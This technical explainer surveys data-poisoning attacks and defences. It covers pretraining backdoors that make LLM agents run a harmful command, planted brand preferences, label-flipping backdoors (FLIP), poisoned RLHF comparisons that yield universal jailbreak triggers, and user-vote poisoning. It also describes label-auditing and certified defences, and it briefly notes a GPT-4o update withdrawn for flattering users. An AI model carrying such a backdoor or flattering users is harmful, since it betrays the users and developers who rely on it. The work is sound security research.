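| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is a reasonable measure of an attacker's chances if the agent will meet the trigger many times and one success is enough, but it overstates the chance of success on a single occasion. If the rare-string backdoor had the same 1.8% chance of working on every prompt, and each try were independent, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one hit in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the hits were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

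The clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.0% after the first step and 92.7% after the last. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command.

Even a poison rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of the length used in the study. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string and the largest model. At 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. The rate per try was 0.07%, or about 22 in 32,000 attempts. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

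Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens but produced a barely detectable backdoor, whereas 420,000 tokens were enough for a reliable gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. In five further runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, the command never appeared. The documents in those runs were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment and contained only about 50,000 tokens in total, so the results are not exactly comparable.

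Hu and colleagues' results with a fixed number of poisoned documents show no clear pattern. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, with larger models trained on larger datasets. If success depended on the number of poisoned documents, these figures should be similar. If it depended on their percentage of the dataset, success should fall steadily as the datasets grow. But each figure comes from a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle-sized model that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so chance may explain much of the 20.8%.

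The content of the documents mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. At the same poison rate and with ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.7% with one version and 3.2% with the other.

### A planted preference that faded

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted an opinion in language models without using a trigger. They chose three pairs of rival companies, such as two carmakers, and added short texts favouring one company in each pair to the pretraining data. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers tested each model on two versions of a sentence with the company names swapped and recorded which version it assigned the higher probability. Models trained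 without poison assigned the higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's chosen company a little over half the time.

At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that increase (about 40%) and the largest kept 2.6 (about 14%). When the poisoned texts had no question-and-answer labels, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

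This looks like the opposite of the agent result, where larger models kept more of the backdoor after post-training. The pattern is less clear at the lowest poison rate, 0.001%. The largest model again lost a larger proportion of its planted preference than the smallest, but it finished with a stronger preference, at 2.3 points against 1.8. With only 20 test items per pair of companies, differences this small may be noise.

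Before fine-tuning, the results fit the constant-count argument rather well, although Graf and colleagues set the poison as a percentage. Because larger models read more text, the same percentage gave them more poison. Converting the percentages into approximate token counts makes it possible to compare models that read similar amounts of poison at very different rates:

| Model | Poison rate (of tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference before fine-tuning |
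|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The poison rate differs tenfold within each pair of rows. The rise in preference is similar within the first and third pairs, and less so within the second. This is only a rough check because model size also varies, but the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than their percentage.

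### Damage that depends on the percentage

For general degradation, the percentage seems to be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, and found that it roughly followed

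$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the tokens. If an attacker has a fixed number of documents and the developer collects ten times as much clean text, $\varepsilon$ falls about tenfold and the damage falls with it.

How fast the damage falls as the amount of poison $\varepsilon$ shrinks depends on the exponent $a$. A simple argument gives $a = 2$. Training on clean data brings the parameters to a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves them a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

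The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, and this produces fractional exponents.

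In that simplified model, $q$ describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful compared with parameters. For $q = 4$, halving the poison would leave 63% of the damage in the first case and 35% in the second. The link to real language models is a hypothesis, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for any particular model.

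The success of an attack that plants false information about one subject may also depend on the poisoned share of the training data about that subject. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular training dataset, and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. The paper's supplement lists how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

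Suppose a corpus contains a million pages about blood pressure and 1,000 about an uncommon drug. Adding 250 false pages on either subject raises the overall poison rate by the same tiny amount, but they would make up 0.025% of the pages about blood pressure and 20% of the pages about the drug. A developer who looks only at the overall rate would miss this difference.

### Why the experiments disagree

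The attacker's aim probably explains much of the disagreement. Producing gibberish is about the simplest task for a backdoor, since any nonsense will do. To produce a harmful command, the model has to get it right in the middle of a task, after post-training has taught it a new way of working. The fine-tuning experiments show a similar gap, since a one-word agreement took about 50 examples and hidden tool calls took at least 750. Souly and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and others in which gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

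Clean data weakens some attacks more than others, depending partly on the trigger. Ordinary web text almost never contains a rare trigger string, so training on more of it does little to make a model unlearn the response to that string. Other training text about two famous carmakers, including any balanced answers in the fine-tuning data, can weaken a planted preference between them. This would help explain why the gibberish backdoor resisted dilution and the planted preference faded, although none of the experiments isolates the cause.

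Hu and colleagues' rare string may have done much worse than ordinary text partly because the test prompts differed. The prompts with ordinary text as the trigger were requests to set up software, where running a command of the harmful kind would be fairly natural. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks such as finding files, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something. The checks without a trigger also used other kinds of task, not the set-up requests. The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects both the trigger and the task around it.

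The studies also measure different things. Graf and colleagues could detect a small change in which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, even if the model would never have written either one. In *SilentCall*, a backdoor that worked 80% of the time would have counted as a failure. The 32-try measure can count a backdoor as a success on a prompt if it works just once in 32 tries.

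The effect of model size is harder to isolate. The largest model in the preference experiment had 1.3 billion parameters and the smallest in the agent experiment had 0.6 billion, so the size ranges overlap only slightly. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main runs on the same 100 billion tokens, which kept both the amount and the percentage of poison constant. This is a fairly good test of size, except that the smallest model trained on 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25. Graf and colleagues increased the data along with model size, so their larger models trained on more poisoned and clean text, but the proportion of the poison's effect that survived fine-tuning still fell. Larger models may be better both at retaining a rare association and at learning from fine-tuning examples that contradict an opinion.

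### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems at the time. The largest model pretrained on poisoned data in these studies had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, since the original result covered only gibberish output from much smaller models. In the later runs with 250 documents, no agent issued the harmful command, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

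Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their models covered less than a tenfold range of sizes, and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. Extrapolating from the results for planted preferences would give the opposite prediction.

Commercial training also includes stages the experiments left out. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Their backdoor always produced the same command. A more dangerous one might insert a different flaw into each program an agent edits, but none of these studies measured how many poisoned documents that would take.

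The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether documents planted on the public web would get through a developer's collection and filtering and affect the finished model. Planting such documents without permission could harm real users, so a convincing test would need a developer willing to train a large model on poisoned data and keep that model out of use.

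## Corrupted labels and how to check them

An attacker who can change labels doesn't have to write documents or get them past a crawler, because the examples are already in the dataset. Entering a wrong label takes one click. Nobody double-checked most of the 60,000 labels that Larkspur bought.

### Where wrong labels come from

Most wrong labels come from people who are tired, badly briefed or paid per item. Their mistakes tend to scatter across the dataset, with more on the hard items. If several labellers secretly use the same chatbot to do the work, they repeat its errors on the same items. Colluding labellers produce a similar pattern on purpose by agreeing which items to get wrong, and one person with several accounts can do this alone.

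Someone who breaks into the labelling company can change labels after the labellers and their checkers have finished. Checks on individual labellers would not reveal this, because the labellers did nothing wrong. To find the changes, the developer would have to compare the delivered labels with a log of what each person entered.

Developers also copy labels from other systems. A malware detector may learn from the verdicts of existing antivirus programs. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns from the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. Anyone who can influence the antivirus program or the teacher can influence the labels. Finally, users supply labels when they press "not spam" or give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, and some users may be attackers.

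### Why random errors mostly wash out

A toy filter groups 1,000 training messages by their wording, then gives each group the label most of its messages carry. Twenty of the messages offer fake tax refunds, and all twenty should be labeled "phishing".

Suppose careless labellers get 20% of all the labels wrong at random. About four of the 20 tax-refund labels will be wrong. The filter follows the majority, so it learns the wrong answer only if at least 11 are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.06%. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip only 11, or 1.1% of the dataset, to let every fake tax-refund message through. If new mail has the same mix as the training data, the filter's accuracy drops by only two percentage points.

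Neural networks tolerate random label errors much as a vote does, because the correct label can still be the most common one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in a dataset of handwritten digits, and still got over 90% accuracy. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, then among 101 pictures of a seven, about 11 are labelled "seven" and about 10 are labelled as each of the other digits. The networks needed considerably more data to learn from such a small difference.

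Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version for certain networks. Suppose there are $K$ classes and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes. The correct label remains the most common one as long as

$$1 - \eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

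A neural network trained on partly wrong labels still approaches the best possible accuracy as its training set grows, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, as in a spam filter.

The proof requires the errors to be spread evenly. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also coped when the errors favoured easily confused classes, so the spread doesn't have to be perfectly even in practice. But an attacker can put all the errors on one kind of example until the wrong label is the most common one there, as with the tax refunds. The overall error rate is a poor guide to whether this has happened.

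### Backdoors planted through labels alone

Early work on chosen flips targeted support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide gap on either side. Examples far from the boundary normally don't affect its position. But flipping the label of one puts it deep on the wrong side, and the training program may move the boundary a long way to accommodate it. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that an attacker could subvert a support vector machine through its training labels, and suggested a correction that made it more robust. In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used optimisation to look for the label flips that would cause the most errors.

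These attacks made a classifier wrong about ordinary inputs. Corrupted labels can also teach a model to respond to a backdoor trigger, even though a labeller can't put the trigger into the images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* with a method called FLIP. They first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, using altered images, and recorded how its parameters moved during training. They then searched for wrong labels that would move a model's parameters in nearly the same directions when it trained on the unaltered images, and kept only the label changes that scored highest.

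This test of FLIP used CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The backdoor was meant to make the model classify trucks with the trigger as deer. The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of flipped labels.

| Trigger and network | 150 flips (0.3% of examples) | 300 (0.6%) | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern, ResNet-32 | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% |
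| Patches in the corners, ResNet-32 | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Three changed pixels, ResNet-32 | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% |
| Faint wave pattern, VGG-19 | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% |

With 1,000 label flips and the wave pattern, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Randomly relabelling trucks as deer took about ten times as many flips to produce a comparable backdoor and reduced accuracy on ordinary images much more.

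*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the wave-pattern result with 1,500 flips. Its version of the patch attack reached only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%, but it used a patch in one corner, while the original used patches in four.

FLIP worked best when Jha and colleagues knew the victim's training images, though they did not need to know the exact network. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 gave a 98% attack success rate on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips, and 40% when the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of a large pre-trained network.

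The attacker must also reach the right labels, which is harder. A labeller who handles one-thirtieth of the images would see only about 33 of the 1,000 that FLIP selects. The attack therefore suits someone who has broken into the labelling company, or a large group of colluding labellers, better than one dishonest worker.

Label poisoning also suits an attacker who supplies the teacher model in knowledge distillation, since the teacher labels all the student's training data. A version of FLIP adapted to distillation got a backdoor into the student. The attacker can adjust the probability that each label gives to every class, which allows finer changes than swapping one class for another. Developers had some reason to think distillation was safe. When Jha and colleagues trained a student on clean images with labels from an ordinary backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the teacher 99.9%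 of the time and on the student 0.2% of the time.

### Preference labels

Assistants learn from preference labels, which are judgements of which of two model outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns to predict these judgements. The assistant then writes replies to many prompts, and training pushes it towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

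In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest labeller in a public dataset of comparisons between assistant replies. The labeller writes a harmful request, adds a trigger to it and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. If the attack works, adding the trigger to any request stops the assistant from refusing it.

Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, was enough to damage a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When requests contained the trigger, the model scored the safe reply above the harmful one 43% of the time, down from 73%. Without the trigger, its accuracy did not fall, even when 10% of comparisons were poisoned.

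The assistant was much harder to backdoor. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, in models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the second stage of training, the labeller no longer judges anything and cannot choose what the assistant writes, so the attack has to work through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it is already designed to handle frequent disagreement among honest labellers.

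They describe 5% as possibly impractical for a real attacker. A rate of 3% was enough when they ran the second stage twice, or when the attacker targeted a single topic such as murder. For all of these figures, they assume that one person both writes the request and judges the replies, that nobody checks the labels, and that the developer uses the same requests in both stages. Having someone else judge the replies would be a simple improvement, because the attacker would then need access to both jobs.

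Rando and Tramèr mostly picked the comparisons to poison at random. A better-informed attacker might need fewer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They used a simplified model that scores each reply from a fixed list of features. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the preferred reply and those of the other one. The comparison's contribution to the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) is

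$$\beta(\sigma(z) - 1)\,v \;\text{ with the honest label, and }\; \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v \;\text{ after a flip.}$$

Here $z$ measures how strongly the model already favours the preferred reply, $\sigma$ converts $z$ to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a training setting. The difference between the two contributions is $\beta v$, which does not contain $z$. A flip therefore has the same effect at every point in training, so an attacker can work out in advance which flips would add up to the desired change.

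The same geometry limits the attacker, because no single flip in this model can change the gradient by more than $2\beta$. An attacker who needs a total change of length $G$ must therefore flip at least $G/(2\beta)$ labels, which is 100 labels when $\beta = 0.1$ and $G = 20$. The actual number could be much higher, or no combination of the available flips might produce the change.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start with an attack that works and search for a smaller set of flips with the same effect on the reward model. The number of flips can be reduced most when the dataset has far more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different sets of flips then have the same effect. The theory treats labels as probabilities that an attacker can adjust smoothly, which real labels are not. Still, it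 gives a reason to think that any published attack may use many more flips than a careful attacker would need.

### Votes from ordinary users

Some companies also train on the votes users give to replies. A user has less power than a hired labeller, who may see two replies to any request, because the user can only vote on what the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) overcame this limit by asking a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voting for the false one whenever the model chose it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of ordinary feedback and simulated votes from such a user.

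In the basic set-up, the researchers poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. They invented an animal and asked the model to choose between a statement that it existed and a statement that it didn't. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

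The attack did much worse when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. In most set-ups, it returned to its pre-attack answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it produced the planted claim 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the basic 200 poisoned examples led the model to write the planted security flaw in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. The effect was smaller when they trained the model with DPO.

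The false news result, in which 100 examples still worked after a hundredfold dilution, is compatible with the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed because the attacks are quite different. Little in ordinary feedback contradicts a particular piece of false news, whereas a backdoor that unlocks every kind of harmful reply has to compete with thousands of comparisons that teach the model to refuse.

None of this shows that a user could do the same to a commercial chatbot. Companies may filter votes, limit the number from each account or leave odd prompts out of training, and Hillel and colleagues could not test these safeguards.

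### Attacks and honest failures outside the laboratory

The best-documented attack on labels targeted Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers try this, since it comes first-hand from the company that runs the filter and the purpose of the reports is hard to mistake. Google did not publish figures on how much the reports changed the filter, so the account is weak evidence of how well such attacks work.

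The VirusTotal case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is less clear. VirusTotal is a service that checks suspicious files with dozens of antivirus programs. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants could not even run, but antivirus programs still labelled them as that ransomware. A detector trained on those verdicts would have learned from broken files labelled as ransomware. The uploads were deliberate, but nobody has publicly identified who made them, shown that they meant to poison a model, or measured any damage to a detector.

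Cinà and colleagues mention another deliberate case, in which extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens as Jewish baby strollers and got them into Google's image search. The tags were false labels and the search results did change, but this could have happened because few other pages matched the phrase, without any model learning from the tags.

The failures reported at labelling companies look more like negligence and cheating than deliberate poisoning. In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* described internal documents from Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, about a project for Google in 2023 and 2024. According to the documents, some contributors had submitted gibberish or chatbot text to get paid. Scale AI disputed the article and said it removed such work before delivery. Nothing in the article suggests that the contributors wanted to change what Google's model did, but an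 attacker could have exploited the same weak checks.

User feedback can also harm a model without an attacker, when people vote honestly for replies they like. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may have contributed.

### Hidden test items

The cheapest check is to hide some items whose correct labels the developer already knows among the items to be labelled. Suppose each labeller gets 20 hidden items with two possible answers each and has to get at least 16 right. Somebody who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time, while an honest labeller with a 5% error rate passes 99.7% of the time.

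An attacker who mislabels only one kind of item can easily pass a check based on randomly chosen hidden items. If 2% of the messages are about fake tax refunds, a random set of 50 hidden items has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and otherwise usually contains only one or two. The developer should therefore include extra items of the kinds an attacker would most want to mislabel. The developer should also replace the hidden items now and then, because labellers who talk to each other can work out which ones are repeated.

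### Several labellers for each item

Asking three people to label each item and taking the majority gets rid of most careless mistakes. If each errs independently 5% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

If one of the three always lies, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two slips:

$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%.$$

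This is worse than a single honest labeller. With five labellers, one liar would bring the error rate down to 1.4%, but two would raise it to 14.3%. If two out of three labellers collude, they can decide every label.

Assigning messages to labellers at random makes collusion much harder. Suppose two of Larkspur's 30 labellers work together. If labellers can pick their own work, the two can choose the same messages. If software instead picks three labellers at random for each message, the two will share only about 0.7% of messages, and they can't choose which ones.

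The first sum also depends on the errors being independent. If three people paste a message into the same chatbot, their agreement will look like strong evidence even though it reflects only one opinion.

Having three people label every item costs roughly three times as much as having one. It is cheaper to have two people label each item and bring in a third only when they disagree. This catches honest mistakes but misses false labels that two colluding labelers agree on.

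### Weighing labellers by their reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is without needing the correct answers. It starts with the majority labels and uses them to estimate how often each labeller confuses one class with another. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

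Say two labellers who are right 60% of the time call a message legitimate, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it phishing. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of phishing are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^2 \approx 8.4,$$

or a probability of 89%. The method goes with the one good labeller against the majority. It can even learn from someone who lies constantly, since a labeller who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right.

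The selective liar is a bigger problem. Imagine an attacker who labels everything carefully except fake tax refunds, and so earns an estimated accuracy of 98%. Two honest colleagues with 85% accuracy call a fake refund phishing, and the attacker calls it legitimate. The odds in favour of phishing are now

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.66,$$

a probability of 40%, so the attacker wins. A simple majority would have given the right answer. Estimating each person's reliability separately for each kind of message would help, but it takes many more repeated labels. The method also fails when most of the labellers share the same error, because it then concludes that the honest minority is unreliable.

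### Confident learning

All the checks so far need information about individual labellers, but a developer who has bought a finished dataset may have only the examples and one label for each. The developer can still use confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, to look for labels that are implausible given a trained model's predictions. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

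Models are often more confident about some classes than others, so a fixed cutoff such as 50% would be unfair to the harder ones. Confident learning instead sets the threshold for each class at the average probability that the model gives to that class on examples that carry its label. Here are ten invented messages:

| Given label | Model's probability of "phishing" | Average probability of the given label |
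|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 80%, 75%, 70%, 40%, 10% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 60% | 82% |

A message labelled "legitimate" is suspicious if its probability of phishing is at least 55%. This flags the last message in the second row, at 60%. A message labelled "phishing" is suspicious if its probability of being legitimate is at least 82%, which flags the one with a 10% probability of phishing. A 50% cutoff would also have flagged the message with a 40% probability of phishing, since its probability of being legitimate is 60%. Confident learning doesn't flag it because neither probability reaches its cutoff.

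This check works well when the wrong labels are a scattered minority. If an attacker has flipped the labels on 18 of the 20 fake tax-refund messages, a model trained on most of them will classify such messages as legitimate with high confidence. It may then flag the two correct labels as mistakes.

Dey and Islam tested confident learning against the FLIP attack with 1,500 flipped labels. To give it good conditions, they based its predictions on features from DINOv2, a public image network that had not been trained on the labels. They then deleted the suspicious images, retrained the victim model and measured the attack success rate.

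| Check | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

The check in the last row uses the same DINOv2 features. It averages the features of all the images with each label and flags any image whose features are closer to another label's average than to its own label's. Each check deleted the same number of images, about 6% of the dataset.

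The choice of features mattered more than the choice of check. Dey and Islam tried another simple test, which compares an image's label with the labels of the most similar images. They measured how often it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. In the dog-and-cat attack, the score was 97% with DINOv2 features but 55%, barely better than guessing, with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels. That model had learned to place the flipped images in their new class, so their labels no longer looked odd.

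A good score of this kind doesn't guarantee a safe model, however. On dogs and cats, confident learning scored slightly higher than the class averages but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. The score covers all 50,000 images, but a developer deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious, and confident learning put far fewer of the flipped labels in that group.

An attacker who knows about the check can also design an attack to avoid it. When Dey and Islam chose flips that would look ordinary to the class-average check, the check found only 1.4% of them. But few flips both look ordinary and help the backdoor. After cleaning with either of the two simple checks, attacks designed to avoid one of them succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for a model trained on correct labels. These experiments all used one set of small photographs, so a developer who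 works with text would have to find a suitable independent model and test it.

### How many labels to audit

Sometimes the simplest option is to have a trusted person relabel a random sample. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, a sample of $n$ contains at least one wrong label with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With 2% of labels wrong and a sample of 150, this is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

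If only 0.1% of labels are wrong, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The number to check is roughly 3 divided by the share of wrong labels. An audit of 150 labels that finds no errors therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 2% are wrong, but it gives no assurance against an attack that needs to corrupt only 0.1%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong label. An auditor who catches only 80% of them would need to check 186 labels instead of 150.

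Grouping the items before sampling can save a lot of this work. Suppose 200 of Larkspur's 60,000 bought labels are for fake tax-refund messages, and an attacker has flipped 110 of them. Those 110 are 0.18% of the dataset, so a purely random audit would need to check about 1,600 labels for a 95% chance of finding one. Within the tax-refund group, 55% of the labels are wrong, so checking four is enough for the same chance. Larkspur has to group the messages by their wording, because grouping them by the suspect labels would put the flipped messages among the legitimate mail.

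The pattern of wrong labels is more informative than a single wrong label, since untampered datasets contain errors too. Dey and Islam counted 1,500 flipped labels in the truck-and-deer attack, of which 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 read "deer". A random audit of 150 images would find four or five wrong labels on average, three or four of which would be "deer". Careless labellers would be unlikely to confuse trucks with deer that often. An auditor who records only the total number of errors would see an error rate of 3% and might well accept it.

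### Guarantees against a limited number of flips

Certified defences guarantee that a prediction will not change if an attacker flips up to a certain number of labels. One method divides the training data into groups and trains a separate model on each. The developer assigns each message to only one group, based on its content and not its label, so one flipped label can affect only one model. The models then vote on every new message.

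Suppose Larkspur trains 101 small filters this way, and 80 of them call a new message phishing while 21 call it legitimate. An attacker would have to corrupt at least 30 filters to reverse the result, making the vote 51 to 50 for legitimate. No set of 29 flips can therefore change the verdict.

Levine and Feizi published this approach in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation. For label flips, they trained every model on all the images but only its own group's labels. For at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images, the prediction was correct and provably safe against more than 300 flips. FLIP starts to work well against an ordinary network at about that number, but it needed 1,000 flips for near-certain success with the wave pattern.

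The guarantee reduces accuracy because each model gets so few labels. Larkspur's 101 filters would have about 594 messages each, perhaps two of them fake tax refunds. Many filters would misclassify tax-refund messages even without an attack, so the vote would be close. The certificate would then cover only a few flipped labels for these rare messages, which are the easiest kind to attack.

Researchers have started to work out similar limits for preference labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a simplified model in which flipping a label changes the gradient by $\beta v$. The length of $\beta v$ is the same for either label, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If the developer thinks an attacker could have flipped up to $K$ labels, the paper's method removes the $K$ comparisons with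 the largest lengths and trains on the rest. Suppose $K$ is 100, the 100 largest lengths are all 0.2 and the next is 0.05. Then 100 flips could change the summed gradient by up to 20 before the removal and by no more than 5 afterwards.

The removed comparisons may all have been honest, and those with the greatest effect when false can also be the most useful for training when true. A milder version of the method keeps them but gives them less weight. In the experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-impact comparisons. The guarantees hold only for the simplified model, and the tests on other kinds of model were small and preliminary. The developer also has to guess $K$ in advance, which leaves the attacker some influence if the guess is too low and discards good data if it is too high.

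## Chaff sent to systems that learn from their inputs

Analysts who face a flood of junk may label it in haste, and their mistakes then enter the next training round. An attacker can cause this just by sending messages that look suspicious, without the "not spam" button that spammers used against Gmail's filter.

### A flood at Larkspur

Suppose Larkspur adds a review queue to its phishing filter. The filter handles 50,000 messages a day and holds back 300 of them (0.6%) because it can't tell whether they are phishing. About 60 of the 300 are phishing. Four analysts can each read 80 messages a day, so they clear the queue with room for 20 more. They get 2% of their verdicts wrong. Each verdict releases or deletes the message, and also becomes a label in the next week's training data.

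An attacker starts sending 2,700 harmless but odd-looking emails a day, and the filter holds all of them. Larkspur's total mail grows by only 5%, but the queue receives ten times as many messages. Each day the analysts read 320 and leave 2,680 unread, so after five working days the backlog is 13,400. Even if the attacker stops then, the analysts can clear only 20 messages of the backlog a day and would need 670 working days to catch up.

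Customers won't wait that long for their mail. Suppose Larkspur instead tells the analysts, from the first day, to close as harmless any message they haven't read by the evening. If they pick messages at random, they read about six of the day's 60 phishing messages and release the rest.

| Per day | Before the flood | During the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Messages held | 300 | 3,000 |
| Messages read | 300 | 320 |
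| Wrong labels | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong labels as a share of all labels | 2% | 2% |
| Phishing messages labelled "harmless" | 1.2 | 53.7 |
| Share of held phishing labelled "harmless" | 2% | 90% |

A manager who watches only the overall error rate will see no change, because the flood adds thousands of messages for which "harmless" is the correct label. But in one working week the firm delivers nearly 270 phishing messages and saves them as examples of legitimate mail. Some customers will report theirs, which corrects part of the damage. The filter learns from the unreported ones to stop holding such messages, and then no analyst sees them.

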